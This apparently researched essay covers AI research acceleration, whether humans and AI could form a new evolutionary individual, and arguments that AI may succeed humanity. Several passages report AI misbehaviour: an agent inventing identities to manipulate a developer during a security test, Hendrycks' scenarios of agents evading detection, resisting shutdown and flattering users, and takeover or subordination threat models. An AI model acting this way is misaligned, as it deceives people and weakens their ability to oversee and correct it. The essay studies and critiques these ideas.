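According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based these numbers on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It used Claude to investigate how people and AI carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model to assign the automation levels, so it was measuring Claude's contribution with Claude.

A rise of this size in six months probably reflects a real change even if the grading was generous. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A task can also move from AL3 to AL4 because the AI needs somewhat less direction, so the index can jump while the amount of research done changes much less.

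The best evidence for the speed itself is METR's estimate of a doubled pace, published on 5 November 2026. METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when its review of the company's February risk report found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR thought the company's staff survey showed little about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

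This time METR had far better access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that from 12 August to 29 October METR could see data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. The estimate covers well-defined tasks and compares the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the increase could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The increase was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores.

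METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then have added roughly 0.7 and other things 0.2.

The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which METR listed itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would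 have shown other companies how to go faster.

Staff gave much higher numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded this as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and finishing one's own tasks faster does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. The gap between 12 times and 1.9 times is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts, but exaggeration would also produce it.

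Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the document accompanying Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more only six weeks earlier. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The difference comes from unreleased models, which hardly anyone outside Anthropic can examine.

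None of this shows that p is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but did not show that the supply had stopped growing. A one-off rise in k could also have doubled the pace. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve, and by how much.

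Such data are scarce. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend on patchy, voluntary disclosures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies also track other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people.

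### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points, and that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles effective research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

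They then compared this threshold with what had happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by a little under half, and the acceleration would die out.

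The calculation is crude, as they say. It averages over a period in which each point was probably becoming more valuable, so the latest points may be worth more than 9%. The Slack polls give some support to this, since the 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that really meant twice as much research effort, and the newer model was less than four or five points ahead, the loop would have passed the threshold. Given METR's opinion of the polls, this is more a reason to measure again than evidence that the loop has passed it.

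Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates appeared in September 2026, and the gap between them shows how poorly anyone can measure the loop.

Noah Smith sums up the wider debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on his blog Noahpinion. Naam's reasons for doubt include data from OpenAI suggesting that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and the likelihood that each gain will take exponentially more money and computing. He also saw no sign that progress was speeding up. METR's report has since weakened that point, but not the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated,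 but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a sudden change instead. He notes that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and, by his account, have now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and have many easy advances that nobody has had time to make. This is plausible for improvements that a computer can check quickly, but less convincing for new training methods that, unlike proofs, can be judged only after an expensive training run.

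Cunningham and colleagues report some evidence on the judgement that research requires. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. They also report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complex debugging.

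Forecasters differ too. An August 2025 study by METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the study's, because an AI system might build its successor no faster than people would.

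### From AI research to the wider economy

Even if the loop sustains itself, that would not be enough to change the growth rate of the world economy, because the loop requires only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. The narrow ones could advance rapidly in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, while the rest of the economy carried on much as before.

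In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) uses this gap to challenge the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes the point more bluntly in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, where he says that Anthropic has only shown faster coding under human control and that general intelligence will require new ideas. He is right that faster coding is a long way from general intelligence, but he was writing before METR's report, which concerns how quickly new models improve and not just how much code engineers produce.

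Progress in a narrow area could also spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovers how to learn new tasks from very little data. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise would still delay the economic effects, and politics could delay them too. By one count, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

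The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. If one were close, productivity growth should be accelerating and the owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income. Writing before today's language models, he concluded that it was not near. Such tests react late, because a laboratory could double its pace several times before national accounts showed any change. But they do measure economic growth, which is what Hanson's growth modes describe.

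So far there has been little effect to detect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is about half a per cent a year, a welcome gain in an economy growing at 2% but far too little to be a new growth mode.

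## What biologists mean by an evolutionary transition, and whether AI fits

Faster economic growth would not by itself put AI beside the origin of complex cells. That comparison belongs to the theory of John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who drew up a list of eight major transitions. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* goes through the list to see which events researchers could imitate with robots that evolve. In plain terms, the eight are:

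1. Self-copying molecules came to live together inside primitive cells.
2. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined up in chromosomes.
3. DNA took over from RNA as the genetic material.
4. Simple cells gave rise to complex (eukaryotic) cells, which have a nucleus.
5. Organisms that had cloned themselves began to reproduce sexually.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
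7. Solitary animals formed colonies in which only some members breed.
8. Primate societies became human societies, through language.

These events don't all meet the same criteria. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry mainly looked for changes in how "information is stored and transmitted". They also noticed that things able to copy themselves independently before a transition could afterwards do so only as parts of something larger. Language meets the first criterion but not the second, because people who learned to talk still had children of their own. A beehive mostly meets only the second, because its workers leave the breeding to the queen, and bees still pass on their genes much as solitary insects do.

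*Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains how a change in inheritance can change what is able to evolve later. Genes on the same chromosome replicate together, which reduces conflict between them, and natural selection may have favoured chromosomes only for this modest gain in efficiency. But organisms with chromosomes could then develop networks of genes that separate replicators could not.

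Many biologists have since settled on the second, stricter criterion, a new level of individuality, because it gives the theory more unity. Szathmáry still uses both. In their 2023 introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, he, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues apply the term "major evolutionary transition" to the emergence of either a new level of individuality or a new inheritance system. They add that the two often coincide, but not always. Whether AI is a major transition therefore depends on which criterion one uses.

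### How a group becomes an individual

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation, heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and differential reproduction (some members leave more offspring because of the ways in which they differ). Any set of things that meets these conditions is a Darwinian population, whatever they are made of. Rainey gives the example of honeybee colonies. Colonies differ, they produce new colonies, and a new colony resembles its parent because its members descend from a single queen. Natural selection can therefore act on whole colonies, as well as on the bees and on the cells inside each bee. These levels can conflict, as when a cancer cell does well for a while by dividing when it shouldn't but harms the body it belongs to.

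In an evolutionary transition in individuality, a group as a whole starts to meet Lewontin's conditions, and its members lose much of their independence. A *fraternal* transition joins relatives, such as cells that stay together after dividing. The members are nearly identical, so heredity is easy to explain, but biologists have to work out how the group came to reproduce as a whole. An *egalitarian* transition joins unrelated partners, such as the two microbes whose merger produced the complex cell. Each partner could already reproduce by itself, but biologists have to explain how they came to reproduce together and pass the partnership on to their offspring.

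Both kinds of transition seem to need something to get them started. Natural selection cannot act on groups until they reproduce, but group reproduction is complicated, and complicated traits usually come from natural selection. Rainey's solution is *ecological scaffolding*, in which the environment supplies the conditions that groups cannot yet provide themselves.

He asks the reader to imagine bacteria in a pond that need to reach the oxygen at the surface, where they can grow only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat then drifts across and colonises the empty reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so mats can differ. Colonising a reed amounts to reproduction, and each new mat resembles its parent because it grows from one of the parent's cells. Cells that grow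 slowly but produce more glue may now do better than faster cells, because their mats last longer. The bacteria have started to evolve as groups without any ability to form a multicellular organism.

### The red and green bacteria

Rainey's 2023 paper also reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on the egalitarian case. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in the fluorescent protein they made, one red and one green. A community with equal numbers of each looked yellow.

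The experimenters put equal mixtures of the strains into 60 wells, each holding one community. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities to reproduce and discarded the rest. They put two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community into separate wells of fresh food, which restored the total to 60. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or about ten weeks.

The sampling created variation. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will usually contain between 40 and 60 red ones, so two offspring of the same community can start out slightly different in colour. Growth in the wells then increased the differences, because green cells multiplied faster than red ones.

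In one arm of the experiment, Rogers and McConnell chose the 30 communities at random, and green cells took over completely. In the other arm, they chose the communities closest to yellow. Yellow communities persisted because selection on communities overcame selection on cells, which still favored green inside each well.

At the start, neither strain helped the other. The success of each depended on the other's presence only because of the rule for choosing communities. Rainey expects that under such a rule the bacteria would eventually evolve ways to keep the balance themselves. Suppose one community in ten resembles its parent, and then a mutant red cell appears that interacts with green cells in a way that raises the rate to one in two. Communities with the mutant would soon replace the rest. In mathematical models, such interactions can keep the mixture stable even after the outside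 selection stops.

The experiment did not get that far. It showed that an outside rule can make selection act on a partnership, but the bacteria still depended on people to measure their colour every two days. Anyone who applies the idea to humans needs to say who or what would do the experimenters' job.

### Children who inherit their parents' AI

Rainey thinks it very unlikely that people will ever form something like a beehive. Human societies differ and compete, but he compares one displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of the United Kingdom, because the winner expands without producing offspring societies that resemble it. A government could in principle assign people to groups, forbid them to have children outside their group, and split any group that reached a target. But people would have strong reasons to break such burdensome rules, so somebody outside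 the groups would have to enforce them indefinitely.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes that human society is already undergoing a transition in individuality. He compares societies over 12,000 years by their size, their division of labour and how hard it is for members to leave and survive alone. The largest society grew from hundreds of people to billions. Hunter-gatherers had perhaps two to four distinct roles, while a current American list of occupations has 5,412. This is good evidence that people have become more dependent on each other, but he does not measure reproduction by whole societies. In the same journal issue, Daniel McShea gives four reasons to doubt that any such transition has happened or will happen soon.

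Rainey thinks the conditions would be much easier to arrange for a partnership between people and AI. In his thought experiment, a law requires everyone to have an AI device that learns from its user, and requires parents to have the contents of their devices copied to their children's. If the devices also affect how long people live or how many children they have, the pairs of person and device would vary, pass on their characteristics and reproduce at different rates. The people would reproduce in the usual way and the devices by copying, with no change to human DNA.

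The law does what the plastic plate and the selection rule did for the bacteria. Rainey expects people and devices to become more dependent on each other until the law is no longer necessary. He also suggests that copying from only one parent might work best, as it does for mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria generally come from one parent, and inheriting them from both would create conflicts. He worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with the devices' contents to steer people's behaviour.

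Rainey called this kind of transition "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but natural selection would take far longer. The bacterial communities went through 35 generations in ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations take roughly a thousand years. AI devices could adapt to their owners much faster, and people could come to rely on them within a few years. But this would be learning and habit, which don't require natural selection on the pairs.

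Keeping the inheritance within families would also be hard. In the same paper, Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units if babies received microbes only from their mothers and acquired no others later. A device with an internet connection takes in material from outside the family, and its manufacturer can replace the underlying model for every customer overnight. Families would then differ mainly in their stored memories and settings. Selection could still act on those differences, but there would be much less variation than Rainey's simple picture suggests.

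Rainey also argues that AI differs from earlier tools because it can learn from a person's actions and respond to them immediately, with a good deal of independence, so dependence between the two could develop rapidly. He grants that hammers are strikingly similar to AI in that they too can affect survival, and their design changes as people use them and pass on what they learn.

This is a difference of degree, though a large one. Rainey adds a clearer distinction in his 2026 paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. A beaver's dam or a tool can outlast its maker, but it usually remains part of the next generation's environment, whereas an inherited AI device would belong to the system that links parents to offspring. By that standard, the family hammer would qualify too if a law gave every child a copy. But selection would have almost no effect in that case, because one family's hammer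 is about as good as another's, while AI devices could differ in ways that mattered much more.

### Three ways AI could become part of an individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, look beyond personal devices to an AI system spread throughout society that does not replicate but works as a unified whole. The system learns from people and shapes them in turn, and it probably also modifies its own code. Bownds (2025) reprints this passage in a blog post of the same title. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises the possible outcome, in which people would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub.

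The institute lists early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partner and access to education, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These effects are plausible, and some could affect who has children. But if the AI system never reproduces, it is unclear what the offspring of the combined individual would be.

Rainey's 2026 paper distinguishes three routes to an evolutionary transition and introduces the term "autogenic" for transitions that begin inside a single lineage. The merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell is an imperfect model for AI, because the microbes came from separate lineages, whereas humans made AI.

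In the first route, AI persists but does not reproduce. Rainey puts present-day language models here, along with the kind of system he and Hochberg described. Developers update these models and people adapt to them, which can change the conditions under which humans evolve. AI may therefore act as a scaffold, as the reeds did for the bacteria. But only the people reproduce, so human-AI pairs do not produce new human-AI pairs. In a borderline case, institutions might allow people to have children only if they used a particular AI system. Selection would then favour people who worked well with it, and Rainey thinks this would move towards a transition without completing one.

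Some biologists would question the emphasis on reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population whose members never reproduce can still evolve if their interactions with the environment affect which of them last. If so, natural selection could act on AI systems that never reproduce, since some stay in use while others disappear. But a person and an AI system would still have to succeed or fail together to become one individual.

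**In the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own.** They could then form partnerships with people, much as the ancestors of the complex cell did with each other. The partners would start with separate interests, so the partnership would need some way of punishing cheats or choosing reliable partners. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are close to evolving by themselves, and Szathmáry is among those who have warned about it. Even a population of evolving AI systems would not be a human–AI individual until its success became tied to that of particular people.

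**In the third route, AI passes from parents to children as part of human development.** This is the thought experiment about inherited devices, and Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Like the second route, it could end with AI as part of human inheritance, but here the AI starts as a human product rather than an independent partner.

Rainey also suggests that the process could begin with companies, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm put its routines, knowledge and training methods into a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place, recruit new staff and create a second firm resembling the first. If the more successful firms produced more copies, selection could act on combinations of business and AI. Rainey expects that these firms would hire and keep people who complied with the system's decisions.

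Copying firms seems more practical than inheritance through families, because a firm can copy itself in months and has a financial reason to do so. Franchises already use operations manuals in a similar way. An AI system could store far more of what experienced employees know than a manual can, which would make the copies more faithful. But the firm would hire its people, and their children would inherit neither the job nor the system. A lineage of firms would therefore be a different evolutionary individual from the human–AI pairs in the thought experiment.

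*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) presents the paper as a guide to recognising an evolutionary transition rather than a forecast of one. It also announces a workshop on the topic in Plön, Germany, in November 2026.

### What people could lose

Rainey's warning about such a transition comes from the history of the complex cell. Of the two microbes that merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genes and is subject to the nucleus. Rainey argues that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position:

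1. In every known transition, the parts of the new individual lose much of their autonomy.
2. The parts do not necessarily share control equally.
3. Selection on the whole favours whatever arrangement works best for the whole, regardless of which part came first.
4. AI may be better placed than people to coordinate information, development and reproduction.
5. Therefore people could become essential but subordinate parts of an individual that began with their own invention.

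The third premise is the most unsettling, since it removes the assumption that people will stay in charge because they built the machines. The fourth is much less certain because it depends on what future AI can do and what people allow it to control. The whole argument applies only once selection acts on the combination, which is not the case with current models.

Hochberg is less worried by this prospect. In the institute's 2025 release, he says it would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the resulting organisms, but a stable whole does not necessarily serve the interests of its parts, and people, unlike mitochondria, have plans for their lives. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg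 want the relationship with AI steered by people so that people keep their agency.

An evolutionary individual does not have to think as a single unit. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) proposes a separate test for whether it does. A person and an AI system would form a *cognitive individual* if they jointly maintained memories and ideas, could use them for many purposes, and could correct them over time. Natural selection could act on a pair that met none of these conditions, and two partners could become closely integrated in their thinking without ever reproducing as a pair.

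Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI. At the first, a person uses AI as a tool and could stop without changing how they normally think. At the second, AI helps people organise or find information while they still set the goals. Shi considers this level common today. At the third, the person and the AI develop a stable routine of responding to each other. At the fourth, their shared history affects what both do next, which Shi thinks is possible with some agents. The fifth is the shared thinking just described, which he says nobody has established.

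Under Shi's definition, heavy use of a tool is not enough for a person and the tool to think as a single individual. A driver may be lost without a navigation app, but the two do not share a memory of the journey that both can revise. Shi would look for cases in which a person's recollection changes the AI system's record, and the record later changes what the person remembers or infers. Researchers could test for this over months of use. Shi acknowledges that his definition is a theoretical choice, but it avoids treating every useful assistant as part of its owner's mind.

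### How AI compares with earlier cases

The table applies both criteria to five cases. The three middle columns show whether Lewontin's conditions hold for the combined unit, such as the whole cell or the person together with the device.

| Combined unit | New way to store or pass on information? | Variation | Heredity | Differential reproduction | New evolutionary individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
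| **Eukaryotic cell** | Partly: two sets of genes now pass on together | Yes | Yes: offspring receive both partners | Yes: whole cells divide at different rates | Yes |
| **Beehive** | No clear change from solitary bees | Yes | Yes, through the queen | Yes: some colonies found more colonies | Yes |
| **People and language** | Yes: people can pass on what they have learned in words | Yes, mostly between communities | Partly: children learn from parents and many others | Not as a separate unit | No |
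| **People and a present-day language model** | Yes, on a loose reading | Little, where people share the same model | No reliable rule for passing on the pair | No: only the people reproduce | No |
| **Person and inherited AI device** | Yes, on a loose reading | Yes, if devices differ between families | Yes, if the law requires copying | Yes, if devices affect how many children people have | Yes, on Rainey's account, but hypothetical |

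Language is the most awkward case for Rainey. Children nearly always learn their parents' language, and a person who could not communicate would have trouble surviving or finding a partner. Yet he thinks language did not create a new individual, though an inherited device might. He says language depends on the people who use it, but his 2023 paper describes devices as fully dependent on humans from the start.

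Language and Rainey's devices are easier to tell apart by how closely inheritance follows families. Children who grow up in the same village speak in much the same way, whoever their parents are, so selection has few differences between families to act on. Rainey's devices would carry what each set of parents had taught them, but the more a device learns from the internet and its manufacturer, the more it resembles a shared language. Whether an inherited device could support a transition depends heavily on how much of its content remains specific to the family, and today's models are a poor fit because they are trained centrally.

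### Whether writing and printing would count too

AI does better under the weaker criterion, which requires only a new way to store and transmit information. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025) presents digital technology as the latest in a series of information transitions running from the first replicating molecules through language. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) counts only three great transformations in the history of information on Earth: life, language and the current AI revolution. It treats writing as part of the language stage.

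Writing seems to count as an evolutionary transition by itself. Before writing, knowledge had to pass through people's memories, and a community could lose it when the last person who knew it died. A clay tablet could preserve the same knowledge for readers born centuries later. By Carmel's estimates, the largest societies grew from thousands of people to more than a million between about 5,800 and 4,400 years ago, when the first cities and writing emerged. This makes writing at least as strong a candidate as AI, whose main effects have yet to happen, although it doesn't show that writing caused the growth.

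Printing is a weaker candidate. It made copies much cheaper and more consistent, but a printed page stores words in essentially the same way as a handwritten one. Someone who cares mainly about the speed and scale of transmission would still include printing, but would then have to consider the telegraph, radio and the internet too. On a list that broad, AI's inclusion would be little evidence that it belongs with the origin of complex cells.

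Those who think AI is special can reply that books only store information, while AI also processes it. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* argues that earlier machines followed explicit procedures, whereas language models can handle complex, open-ended material that previously only human brains could process. *Cognition spaces* (2026) makes a related argument about memes, the words, ideas and practices that spread from person to person. It notes that for most of history memes could exist only in minds and social institutions, and suggests that the way people and language models now influence each other may be a new evolutionary transition. A book can preserve an idea after everyone who believed it has died, but a language model can also combine that idea with another or explain it to somebody in a different way.

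This is a real difference between AI and writing, and it may matter more than any difference in storage. But using it as the test replaces the original criterion with a new one about processing information. If processing information is enough for a major transition, the first nervous systems should also qualify, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not list them.

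## AI as a successor species or a new kind of society

Many people who call AI the next stage of evolution mean something other than a transition of the kind on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list. Some mean that machines will replace people as the leading form of intelligence on Earth. Others mean that AI is an agent or a species rather than just a tool, or that intelligence has always grown through larger and better-organised societies, which AI systems are now joining. These ideas are looser than Rainey's but better known, and there are serious arguments for some of them.

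### Machines as successors

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in "Darwin Among the Machines" that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who quote Butler in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), complain that many early predictions of this kind treated natural selection as a drive towards perfection, with machines as the obvious next step. Natural selection has no such aim, and organisms can thrive after becoming simpler, as tapeworms did after they lost their gut.

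Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, does not need that assumption. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
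3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. Therefore AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

The first premise is true, but people have sometimes held back from a technology even without a world government. Scientists could probably have cloned a person by now, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has. But cloning people was never going to make anyone very rich, so holding back was much easier than it would be with AI.

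The fourth premise is harder to judge. Smith's tiger story also depends on it, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, supports it with the example of gorillas, whose survival now depends on people. Among people, however, power does not reliably go to the most intelligent. Sutton can reply that differences in intelligence among people are far smaller than the gap between people and a superintelligence. That seems right, but the premise then relies on comparisons between species, which may not apply to AI because gorillas did not design humans or influence what humans would want.

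Even if the prediction is correct, succession could be a disaster. Butler made the prediction and then called for every machine to be destroyed, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect in *Mind Children* (1988), describing intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, the children of our minds rather than our genes. Sutton says people can choose, to some extent, whether to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it or as a stranger and be horrified.

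This way of thinking alarms Hendrycks. He quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who says that humans will not "remain the crown of creation" and accepts this because the universe is moving towards greater complexity. Hendrycks thinks such writers confuse evolution with progress. He adds that even someone who wants machines to fill the cosmos should not hurry, because slowing down would mean losing at most a few galaxies a year, whereas a mistake could destroy everything. The successors might also suffer if evolution led them into arms races that waste resources and leave nobody better off.

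Supporters of succession who argue that greater intelligence is valuable in itself, rather than appealing to evolution, still need to defend that claim. Intelligence can serve terrible ends, and it is hard to see why anyone should be proud of a universe full of brilliant machines that felt nothing. Comparing AI to children doesn't supply the missing argument, because most parents are proud of their children without expecting to be displaced by them in their own lifetimes.

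### Agents, species and tools

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that earlier inventions were tools because people had to decide how to use them, whereas existing AI can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. An AI system could, for example, choose a bomb's target, which the bomb itself cannot do. Harari therefore calls AI an agent, meaning something that makes its own decisions, and not just a model that runs in a loop with tools.

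But "decide" covers very different things. A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. An AI travel agent may choose the flights and the hotel, but its user chose to go on holiday. Harari's defenders can answer that the choice of means sometimes matters as much as the choice of goal. The agent that invented identities to manipulate a software developer was taking a security test set by people, but its methods were still alarming.

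Harari is right that the ability to make decisions makes AI different from a bomb, but something that makes decisions can still be a tool. A sheepdog makes decisions all day, some of them better than the farmer's, and the farmer still uses it to move sheep.

In a 2024 TED talk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested thinking of AI as a new "digital species", though he told the audience not to take this too literally. He argued that "tool" is a poor word for systems that can talk, remember, plan and act. The metaphor can help people think about what a system might do without instructions, but it can also mislead them into assuming that AI already has its own interests to defend, as animals do.

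The computer scientist Edward Lee had taken the comparison more literally in a 2017 essay on his site, Plato and the Nerd, where he described computer programs as "technospecies". He gave Wikipedia as an example because it reacts to its surroundings, needs electricity and repairs vandalism. This shows less than Lee suggests, since a refrigerator also reacts to its surroundings and needs electricity.

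Lee's account of how software changes is more convincing. The French philosopher Alain observed that boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats. Badly designed boats sank and nobody copied them, so in a sense the sea shaped the boats. Lee thinks human culture shapes software in much the same way. Programmers combine pieces of older programs, users keep what helps them, and the rest disappears. Because programmers still make deliberate choices, he describes their work as partly design and partly husbandry.

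The influence also runs in the other direction. Wikipedia makes its readers better informed, and they maintain it in return. Modern societies would be in serious trouble if their banking software failed. Lee calls this co-evolution, a looser relationship than the one within Rainey's evolutionary individual.

### Whether competition makes AI selfish

Hendrycks expects natural selection to produce selfish AI. His first premise is that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since AI systems differ, resemble earlier ones and spread at different rates. He does not require them to reproduce, because a model trained from scratch can still inherit data and designs from its predecessors. His second premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads one's own information, often at the expense of others.

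This kind of selfishness needs no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. This makes the mother ready to mate sooner, so the habit spreads. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one that a company can easily switch off and another that it relies on every day. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if neither system cares about surviving. He also imagines some firms telling their AI agents not to break the law, and others telling them only not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options, so it will often make more money.

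Cooperation also evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people. Animals often help others that can help them in return, and people might have little to offer a much more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, so AI systems would favour each other. He remarks that people are more closely related to cows than to AI, and few would want AI to treat them the way people treat cows.

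However, his definition of selfishness is very broad. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody unemployed is often behaving selfishly. The power loom also automated work and left people unemployed. It is much easier to show that selection favours this sort of selfishness than to show that it favours lying or resisting shutdown.

Boudry and Friederich make the related objection that Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and a process can satisfy them while differing greatly from evolution in the wild. AI companies borrow improvements from one another, so their models do not form separate family lines. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes, whereas evolution in the wild works mostly through small, undirected ones. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domestic animals, which breeders select for traits such as obedience. The table lists the differences.

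| | Wild animals | Farm animals | Commercial AI models | AI that copies itself unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of differences** | Mutation and sexual reproduction | The same, plus planned crosses | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers | Copying errors, or changes the system makes to itself |
| **Who decides what reproduces** | Nobody | The breeder | Developers and buyers | Nobody |
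| **What tends to spread** | Traits that help animals survive and breed | Traits the breeder wants | Traits that developers test for and buyers like | Traits that help the system avoid deletion |

Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix, replying that people who seem to choose freely are often just doing what competition requires. On his view, almost all industrial AI development therefore already counts as natural selection. But farmers have also competed for centuries without producing murderous cows, because competition between breeders spreads whatever traits their customers pay for.

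Competition for customers can also spread faults that customers don't notice or choose to ignore. Dog breeders competed to produce bulldogs with flat faces, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Hendrycks has a version of this worry that applies whether or not the process is called natural selection. When people reward AI systems for answers that seem right, they also reward convincing mistakes and flattery, so they can select for honesty only as well as they can recognise it.

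Eörs Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels have also challenged the comparison with farm animals. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that farmers select animals for things like milk and wool, which make them no harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before.

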